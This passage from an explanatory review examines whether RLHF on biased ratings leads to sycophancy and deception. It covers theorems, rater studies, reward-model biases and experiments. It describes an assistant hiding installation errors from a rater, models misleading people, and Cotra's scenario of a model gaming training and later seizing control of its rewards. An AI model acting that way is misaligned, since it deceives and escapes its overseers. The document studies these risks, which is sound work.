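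Under weak optimization, only the average rewards matter, so sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Strong optimization gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the effect on sycophancy. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 1% are charming enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then score −0.96 on average. Starting from 10%, sycophancy falls to about 6% at β = 1 but rises to about 32% under stronger optimization, at β = 0.5. A developer who tested only β = 1 would conclude that the reward was safe to optimize.

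Another way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for this method, with the reward's rank in place of its exponential. Because only the rank counts, the size of the raters' bias can stop mattering. Suppose every flattering answer scores slightly above every accurate one, and the language model flatters 10% of the time. Best-of-10 sampling then returns flattery whenever at least one of the ten answers flatters, which happens about 65% of the time, whether raters favoured flattery 51% of the time or 90%.

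Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers. If the Bradley–Terry model fits these choices, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when the average of ln(p/(1 − p)) over the comparisons is positive, where p is the probability that the agreeing answer wins. This condition is not the same as agreeing answers winning most of the time. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement about 54% of the time overall, but the average is −0.09, so weak optimization makes the model slightly less sycophantic. When the Bradley–Terry model fits poorly, the result still holds if the raters' bias is large compared with the misfit.

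Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, a separate group of raters would be preferable. Shapira and colleagues also found that public reward models scored agreement higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tried, and that best-of-N sampling raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others.

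Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic, while keeping the rest of its behaviour as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would produce. In the flattery example, λ is 0.405 points, equal to the lead that the raters gave to flattery, and the model still flatters 10% of the time, as it did before training.

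To apply the penalty, developers need to know which prompts contain false claims and which answers endorse them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that ratings cannot supply this kind of outside information. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a small trained classifier could detect agreement, but they warn that such a detector would make errors and that training against it might exploit them. Agreement is often implicit, as when an answer selects only facts that favour a claim without explicitly endorsing it. Shapira and colleagues have proved that the correction is minimal but have not tested it in a full training run.

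The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a perfectly optimized policy. This assumption is useful for item 20 because it removes estimation error. Optimization makes sycophancy worse whenever the covariance is positive, even if the reward model predicts the raters as well as the Bradley–Terry form allows. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preferences rather than a failure to model them. In practice, limited data and imperfect training could strengthen or weaken the effect.

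### Limits on learning from biased labels

The covariance results take the reward as given. Other theoretical work studies how much even the best possible learner must lose when some of its feedback is wrong.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers raters who are biased on a fraction α of prompts, which he calls the hard ones. He constructs two possible worlds in which the better answers differ only on hard prompts. A learner that picks the wrong world loses an amount γ of average reward. Labels on all other prompts are coin tosses and carry no information. On hard prompts, the label favours the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Gaikwad states that after n comparisons, any learner must in the worse of the two worlds still lose at least

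(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

Here κ measures how much one label on a hard prompt helps to tell the worlds apart. If 5% of prompts are hard and ε is 0.1, this minimum loss is about 17% of γ after 100 comparisons and about 0.4% after 1,000. The bound shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate, so it implies a delay rather than a permanent barrier, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

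Gaikwad's remedy is a "calibration oracle" that flags the hard prompts. The learner can then ask for ratings only on flagged prompts and use the majority rating to infer which world it is in. With the same numbers, about 230 ratings of flagged prompts bring the expected loss below 1% of γ. Since only one prompt in twenty is hard, the learner has to look through about 4,600 prompts to find that many. According to Gaikwad, this total matches the lower bound up to constant factors, so the oracle reduces the number of ratings needed but doesn't change how the total number of prompts depends on α and ε.

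However, the proof is inconsistent with the definition. Suppose answer A is better in the first world and answer B in the second. By the definition, raters favour the better answer 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second, so A wins 60% of comparisons in both. Because the labels are statistically identical, no number of them can distinguish the worlds, and a majority vote on the flagged prompts returns A in both. The proof assumes that the labels favour A in the first world and B in the second. Both bounds hold under that assumption, but it describes weakly informative labels rather than reliably misled raters. If raters are reliably misled, an oracle that only flags hard prompts is not enough. It would also have to reveal whether the majority is wrong on those prompts, as an answer key would. Gaikwad presents the work as open to revision, and he describes simulations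 without reporting their results.

A 2026 result puts an explicit cap on the raters' errors. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that receives one label from each of M sources in each of K rounds. The sources might be people, reward models or automated checks. In every round, each source's probability of preferring one option can differ from the ideal probability, and the differences for any one source add up to at most ω over all the rounds. Regret here is the total over all K rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Shi and colleagues give a method whose regret is at most

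√(K/M) + ω

and prove that no method can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms. The first term comes from random error, and adding sources reduces it. The second comes from the sources' departures from the ideal, and adding sources does nothing to it. With 10,000 rounds and 25 sources, the first term is 20, and quadrupling the number of sources would halve it. If ω is 100, this would hardly matter.

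The loss also depends on how the learner handles the labels. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools the labels as if they were unbiased loses about ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With the same numbers, the loss reaches that maximum, so pooling gives no guarantee. Their method reweights the comparisons to keep imperfect labels from distorting the estimates, and this reduces the loss to about ω.

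How reassuring the result is depends on how ω grows. If errors are confined to an early period, ω stays fixed while K increases, and the average loss per round goes to zero. But if a systematic preference for confident prose shifts the raters' choices by 20 percentage points on 5% of comparisons, ω is about 0.01 · K, and the guaranteed bound on the average loss per round never falls below the order of 0.01. The theorem holds ω fixed, but optimization can increase it, because ω has to cover whatever comparisons the learner generates. A learner that drifts towards confident prose will generate the biased comparisons more often, and if it ends up producing only such comparisons, ω rises to 0.2 · K.

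### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters discussed so far saw everything and misjudged it. But when an AI system acts in a browser or a terminal, raters may see only a summary or a log of what it did, so even a rater who reasons well can give wrong ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from such ratings.

In their model, a rater sees an observation, forms a belief about which events might have produced it, and rates it by the average value of those events. Ordinary RLHF takes this to be the value of the events themselves, so it learns how good things look to the rater. Let J be the true average value of a policy's behaviour and J_obs the value it appears to have. Raters overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

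J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If neither the truly best policy nor the policy that looks best is optimal by the other's standard, moving from the first to the second lowers J and raises J_obs, so the left side goes up. On the right side, E⁺ must go up, E⁻ must go down, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better because raters overestimate it more, and the second overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. They prove that when each state of the world always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two.

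Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that they never appear. Suppose an openly reported failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and skipping the installation 0. A rater who sees no message about the installation can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid a failure, she values the silence at −0.6, and hiding a failure earns far more than reporting it. If she thinks the chance is 90%, she values the silence at −5.4, and reporting earns more. Her suspicion stops the deception only if she puts the chance above 5 in 6.

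Too much suspicion causes the opposite fault. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default, and a very sceptical rater assumes that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to prove that it did the work by producing verbose logs, which the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting showing the supervisor how much they did in the past week, which leaves no time to plan the next one.

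None of this requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues define deception as behaviour that produces false beliefs and serves some end other than the truth. Here that end is a higher reward, and training can select for the behaviour even if nothing in the model represents the rater's beliefs.

Lang and colleagues then ask what developers could recover if they knew exactly what the rater would believe after each observation. Developers could work backwards from her ratings to the values behind them. In the verbose-log example, this identifies her values completely, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. In the hidden-error example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. Very different values are compatible with that average,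 including some that make suppression the best policy. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and they show that some of the values it allows can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of these examples with simulated raters. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values. This matters because nobody can write down a real rater's beliefs exactly. In a complicated environment, a rater doesn't have beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so they suggest modelling only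 her expectations about the features that affect the reward.

### From a biased reward to catastrophe

These theorems measure lost reward, the rate of sycophancy, or the gap between how good a system looks and how good it is. None of them treats irreversible outcomes separately, so a loss of half the achievable reward could describe either a dull chatbot or the death of a population. An argument from a biased reward to Yudkowsky's fourth premise, that perfect maximization kills, has to show what the highest-rated outputs would be.

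A chatbot whose raters read everything it writes might become nothing worse than flattering, but Lang and colleagues' model allows a more serious failure. In the model, two courses of action that produce the same observations get the same rating, so a perfectly concealed disaster is rated as highly as a real success. Maximizing the rating gives a system no reason to prefer one over the other. If concealment is easier or more reliable than success, the system will choose concealment. The theorem does not establish that a system could arrange such a disaster, or that doing so would ever be easier than succeeding.

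Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, tried to fill in these steps shortly after Yudkowsky published his list. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagines a company that trains a single powerful model, Alex, on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- companies race to build the most powerful models they can;
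- this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can advance science on its own;
- companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

She doesn't claim that all three are true. She adopts the first and third to make clear what precautions would have to achieve.

Cotra argues that because people misjudge some cases systematically, deceiving them will sometimes earn more reward than honesty. Alex, the model in her scenario, understands its raters well and is good at planning, so it can recognize these situations. Training therefore favours what she calls "playing the training game", which means doing whatever earns the most reward, even when people intended something else. More thoughtful raters would change which behaviour is rewarded, but Alex would then learn what those raters overlook. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as this strategy, and only if training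 contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more.

Some people whom Cotra consulted thought that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, so that training would settle on it even if it got somewhat less reward. Cotra was not persuaded, because she thought it risky to assume that a training process strong enough to produce such a capable model would not lead it to a strategy that predictably gets more. Harris and colleagues later gave a more specific version of the hopeful view, in which models do not copy errors that are complicated to describe.

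Cotra concedes that this behaviour in the laboratory would not by itself be an existential threat. Employees, advertisers and politicians also flatter and mislead the people who judge them, and the harm they do is limited. So far her argument supports only the first three premises of item 20, and the fourth depends on what happens after deployment. In her scenario, the company then runs hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex or more, which do research so much faster than people can follow that people can judge only broad results, such as whether profits are rising. Eventually the copies could take control of whatever determines their rewards, by seizing the data centre, coercing the raters or controlling everything the raters see. She argues that a takeover would then bring more reward than continued service. If the company catches an early attempt and punishes it, training may teach Alex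 to wait until an attempt would succeed.

In Cotra's story, a system that wanted as much reward as possible would gain from taking over even if every rating were correct, because people can't always give the maximum reward. Training works only if better results earn more. In her argument, rater errors explain only why training wouldn't produce an honest model in the first place. The danger comes from a capable planner with broad access to the world and nobody able to check its work. Her ending is closer to item 19 of Yudkowsky's list, on seizing the reward button, than to item 20, in which the system maximizes what raters think. She also argues that a model with quite different goals would probably want to escape human control, and in that case the content of the reward matters even less.

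One objection to the fourth premise is that developers stop training early and penalize departures from the starting model, so the optimization may never reach the extreme outputs on which the premise relies. The formula for the optimum supports this objection only if the weight on the penalty, β, is large enough. Suppose a catastrophic output appears once in a trillion answers from the starting model, and raters prefer it to an ordinary answer 91% of the time, which makes its reward about 2.3 points higher. At β = 1, the optimum produces it about once in 100 billion answers, but at β = 0.1, about once in 100.

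The KL penalty does little to discourage this second outcome, because it depends on how much the answers have changed overall, and a rare disastrous output changes very few of them. Raising the output's frequency from one in a trillion to one in a hundred adds only about 0.2 to the KL divergence, whereas raising flattery from 10% to 86.5% adds about 1.6.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors in the reward occur. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, weakening the KL penalty enough lets the optimal policy achieve arbitrarily high true value. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are less rare, some policies earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to this failure to improve on the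 starting model. Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, which suggests that the first result applies to those models, but they caution that future reward signals may differ.

Actual training is also weaker than the formula, because an algorithm that learns from sampled answers cannot reinforce an output it never samples. A run with a hundred million samples would almost certainly miss an output that appears once in a trillion. Training could still reach such an output in stages, if milder versions of the same behaviour earned reward first and made the next version more likely.

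Limited optimization is therefore a fairly good answer to item 20 as Yudkowsky words it, since he describes a system that maximizes perfectly. It is a weaker answer to Cotra, because in her story training never has to reach a takeover and no rater scores one. Training gives Alex a general habit of seeking reward, and Alex works out how to get reward in circumstances that did not exist in the laboratory. A KL penalty limits how far the model's answers move on the training prompts, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave in new situations. Whether training would instil such a habit is a question about inner alignment, the subject of Yudkowsky's item 16.

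## Measurements of raters and of the reward models fitted to them

The theoretical results assume that raters err in a consistent direction, which is hard to establish for real raters because an odd rating is not always wrong. A rater who scores the same answer differently on two days is unreliable, and two raters who each give steady but different scores disagree, but neither pattern alone establishes a systematic error. To show one, researchers need a standard independent of the ratings, and the ratings must deviate from it in the same direction on the same kind of case.

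### What a rating can be wrong about

Developers often don't state that standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider, supply evidence about a fact, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave.

Suppose a rater marks an answer as harmless. If her job is to extend the developers' judgement, she is wrong if they would have called it harmful, and they can overrule her. If her job is to supply evidence, she is wrong if the answer would do harm, whatever the developers think. If she has authority, she helps decide what the system should treat as harmful, and no further fact can prove her wrong as long as her view of harm is reasonable.

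Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has such authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed to accept its decisions. Several influential projects used the developers' own standard. Coyne quotes the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, as saying it was aligning the model to its own preferences. The team tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. An Anthropic team instead mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne adds that vague instructions leave raters unsure whose standard to apply, so some of their disagreement may come from answering different questions.

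This limits where item 20 applies. Where a representative panel has authority, the intended reward is whatever the panel decides, so the gap h − u between rater reward and intended reward is zero by definition. Such a panel could decide that a chatbot should be gentle with grieving users, but not that Jacob Zuma is still the South African president. A rater who prefers the answer that names him has made a mistake, regardless of her authority.

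### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a natural place to look for a regular, easily described error. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested, then looked for its source in hh-rlhf, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a response's chance of being preferred.

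The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Because the regression's list of features would fit on one page, this result supports the "compactly describable" part of Yudkowsky's claim as it applies to the raters' behaviour, but it does not show which parts of that behaviour are errors.

No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also improved a response's chances. Because the regression holds the other features fixed, it implies that raters gave some credit for agreement in addition to truth, at least as GPT-4 judged truth.

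However, the regression does not distinguish users who are right, and so deserve agreement, from users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, makes this distinction. A language model classified the users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On two sets of test examples, its judgments matched human ones about 92% of the time. The study applied this grader to hh-rlhf, to data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers to their own questions, and to Community Alignment, which contains choices by raters in five countries.

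Their main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

| Users' claims | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
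| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. In the remaining comparisons, raters in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time, close to the 60% preference that strong optimization amplified in the earlier flattery example. But many of these raters were rewarding agreement with users who were right. In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, raters favored agreement with invalid moral claims by only 3.4 points.

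Chatbot Arena looks much more like the pattern that item 20 describes, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly where the grader judged the user to be wrong. These voters also wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjectured that shared misconceptions would do the most damage when raters judge responses to their own prompts. The result is consistent with that conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways. The 23.4-point figure also depends on a language model's judgement that a moral claim is invalid, and such judgements are hardest to defend for moral claims.

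The three groups of raters did not follow a single pattern. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the margin for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. But they warn that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and the reward model may still learn that agreement itself is good. That would be a fault in how the reward model generalizes, and more ratings of replies to mistaken users could correct it.

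### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test in which the correct answers were known. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each prompt, they compared a sycophantic response, which argued for the misconception, with a truthful one. The sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

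The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher 95% of the time when the alternative was a correction that gave no reasons. This comparison is a little unfair, since the reward model may have been rewarding detail. When the truthful response explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic one. But on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

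Human raters showed a similar weakness. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Vanity does not explain this result, because none of them was the user in the prompt. They had trouble telling a good argument for something false from a good argument for something true, so in Coyne's terms they failed as sources of evidence.

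A larger panel would correct these mistakes by majority vote if they were spread evenly over the misconceptions, but not if most raters were wrong about the same ones. An average rate for the whole set cannot distinguish these cases. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, so its 45% is the share of misconceptions on which it would favour the falsehood every time.

Sharma and colleagues tested the consequence by asking a model for 4,096 sycophantic responses to each misconception and using a reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always preferred the truth selected a sycophantic response about 25% of the time, presumably because no truthful one was available. The Claude 2 reward model selected one about 75% of the time, so it rejected an available truthful response on roughly half of these misconceptions. Its selections were still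 less sycophantic than the unselected responses.

The same reward model did better when Sharma and colleagues put a short dialogue before each prompt in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The raters supplied no new information, so the reward model must already have represented some difference between a truthful response and a pleasing one. This supports the hope that a model trained on flawed ratings keeps a usable notion of correctness, but only modestly, because the prompted version still fell well short of the ideal judge.

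Sycophancy also has sources other than rater error. Some forms of sycophancy increased when Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier training on text and on sample answers probably contributed.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings are answers of this kind. They looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or nearly the same item in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts are. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.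 About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and about 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

A PRISM rater scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that differed only in wording. These examples show unreliability, because nobody could state a rule that predicts the scores.

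Ghafouri and colleagues also report that in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and that inconsistency correlated with the average harm score at −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

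Random ratings can produce this lean towards permissiveness even if no rater has permissive views. Suppose attentive raters would score a prompt at 90, but a fifth of the ratings are random numbers between 0 and 100. The average falls to 82. Random errors near the top of a scale have more room to go down than up, so they lower the average, and collecting more ratings of the same quality leaves it at 82. Comparisons between two answers are safer in this respect because random choices can pull a preference towards 50% but never past it, which weakens the reward without reversing it.

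It is also unclear whether the consistent raters are right, since a person who scores every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent. Removing almost any group from a small panel will also flip some close votes, so the permissive lean may not account for all of the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. Their results show that noise can shift an average, but they do not identify a kind of prompt that raters reliably misjudge, which item 20 requires.

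A second experiment tested whether raters notice when their choices are swapped. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed on only 9% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never noticed. One participant chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

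The 91% figure does not measure how often raters choose wrongly, because Wu made the swaps and ordinary rating work contains none. The participants' original choices may have been sensible. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The experiment does weaken one safeguard, because asking raters to justify a choice that the platform recorded wrongly will seldom reveal the mistake. It gives no evidence that raters' choices err in any particular direction.

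### Experts who disagree predictably

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented mental-health prompts. They used a detailed five-point scale for each of eight qualities, after a 90-minute joint practice session. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts.

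The psychiatrists' scores differed systematically. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for how clearly they stated the limits of an AI system, including 96% of those that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. In an interview, the strictest explained that only an explicit reminder to the user earned a high score. The most lenient first considered whether a response could hurt someone, and the third cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help.

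The strict psychiatrist's rule is short, and a reward model could easily learn it. The scores are therefore regular and can be described briefly, but Jafari and colleagues think they reflect coherent clinical philosophies rather than error. Whether that is right depends on what the developers wanted to know. If they wanted to predict which responses would harm patients, psychiatrists who made conflicting predictions cannot all be correct, and a study of real outcomes could in principle show who was. If they wanted to decide how often a chatbot should mention its limits, there may be no correct answer. On Coyne's account, the three selected psychiatrists would also have no authority to decide this, because they are not a representative sample of the public.

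Averaging does not settle such a dispute. The mean of a 2 and a 4 is a 3, which neither psychiatrist would defend, and a panel with two strict members and one lenient one would produce a different reward from the same responses. The study shows that training and shared instructions can leave large, stable differences between raters, but three raters are too few to show how common each philosophy is.

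Working conditions could bias a whole workforce in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If a fifth of the ratings came from strained raters, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for it would rise by 3 points. Hiring more raters to work under the same conditions would not reduce this bias.

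If strain affects whole offices at once, the data are also less informative than they look. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. All these numbers are illustrative, and the paper measures no raters. The existing evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, whose work overlaps only partly with comparing chatbot answers. Companies that hold the rating records could test the idea by checking whether a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to distressing material. If it does, that would be a clear example of the error Yudkowsky has in mind.

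### What reward models pick up

Developers optimize against the fitted reward, so a rater's error does harm only if the reward model learns it. To test the effect of random errors, Wu reversed some of the labels in hh-rlhf before training. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for a routine check to catch. Reversing 16% halved the average margin by which the model scored the preferred answer above the other, while a larger model's margin halved at about 33%.

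Reversing half of the labels removed all information about what raters liked, yet the reward model trained on them favoured longer answers more strongly than the one trained on clean labels, with a correlation between length and reward of 0.39 instead of 0.16. So a simple bias in a reward model does not prove that raters share it. Some simple biases appear because the model relies on surface features when the ratings are uninformative, and cleaner labels would reduce those.

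*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models for biases, including one that led a standard ranking. The study used questions with known answers and changed one aspect of the response at a time. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the higher score to the one that sounded certain. This is the same preference for confident prose as in the South African example.

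The results for length were less uniform. The oldest of the five models favoured long answers, as people expect of reward models. Several newer ones sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one, evidently because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. All five models also favoured certain positions in a list of options.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these biases without retraining. For hedging, they ran a model on pairs of answers that differed only in whether they hedged, and averaged the difference in its activations. This average gives a direction in activation space, and they subtracted the component along that direction just before the model computed its score. The method substantially reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and reduced the position bias in three of the models. Applying all three corrections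 together lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

This treatment did not work well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly by itself and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement made them favor wrong suggestions less often, but it also made them favor right ones less often or had other drawbacks. The models' preference for the styles of particular language models was weak on average, and Fein and colleagues also class it as a bias that a single direction does not capture.

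Measurements of raters suggest why a reward model's preference for agreement is hard to remove. In hh-rlhf, raters rewarded agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral question, so agreement often indicates a good answer to a reward model trained on such data. "Prefers answers that agree with the user" is as short a description as "prefers answers that sound sure", but removing the preference for agreement also removes useful information. To keep that information, a reward model has to work out whether the user is right, which raters struggle to judge on hard questions.

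None of the five reward models comes with a record of how much of each bias came from its raters, and Fein and colleagues tested no raters. Their experiments show that current reward models have regular, easily stated errors, but not how many of those errors came from people, from the selection of data or from the models' own shortcuts.

Even the removable errors may not stay removed once training resumes. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 paper, argues that reward models rely on several flawed signals of quality that tend to occur together. If developers stop rewarding length, training may instead increase whichever related signal is still rewarded, most likely sycophancy or expressed confidence. A developer who corrects a reward model for length would therefore need to measure sycophancy and expressed confidence again after training against the corrected model.

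## Training experiments in which models exploit evaluators

A systematic error in a reward model does no harm until a language model is trained on that model's rewards. To find out whether the language model learns to exploit raters' mistakes, researchers need human ratings of its outputs and an independent standard to check those ratings against, and few experiments have both.

### A faked grasp and a falling curve

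In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described an early version of RLHF. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. According to OpenAI's announcement, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

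The raters saw the scene from one angle and misjudged its depth. The error was theirs and not just the reward model's, because the method collected new comparisons throughout training. If the raters had noticed the trick, their next choices would have taught the reward model to score it lower. The researchers addressed the problem by adding visual cues to the scene that made distances easier to judge. Real people rewarded a failure that looked like success in this case, but it is an anecdote, and the announcement gives no figures for how often it happened.

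*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), reports similar curves from experiments that involved no human error. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had this reference model label pairs of answers, fitted smaller reward models to the labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the reference model's scores rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

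Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gain in the reference reward closely followed two formulas, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The number a is how fast optimization improves the answers at the start, and b is how fast flaws in the fitted reward reduce that benefit as optimization continues. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-N sampling would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers would raise the fitted reward further but make the chosen answers worse.

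The reference model in this experiment both provides the ratings and defines the intended reward, so the gap h − u between the rater reward and the intended reward is zero everywhere. The whole decline comes from r̂ − h, the error in fitting the ratings. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, as expected for an estimation error. Gao and colleagues showed how strongly an optimizer can exploit a flaw in the reward, but their curves are not evidence for item 20, which concerns the harm that remains when the fit is perfect.

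### Arguments and programs that misled people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing item 20 on language models. The researchers had people judge a model's outputs from before and after training, and checked the verdicts against known answers. In one task, taken from the reading-comprehension test QuALITY, the model gets a long passage and a question with two possible answers, picks an answer and argues for it. In the other, taken from a collection of programming problems called APPS, the model writes a Python program, and a set of tests determines whether it works.

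Wen and colleagues trained models with three different rewards. On QuALITY, one run used a reward model trained on 8,525 scored arguments from the task, and another used a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On APPS, they used a program instead of a reward model. It ran the two easiest tests for each problem and rewarded outputs that passed.

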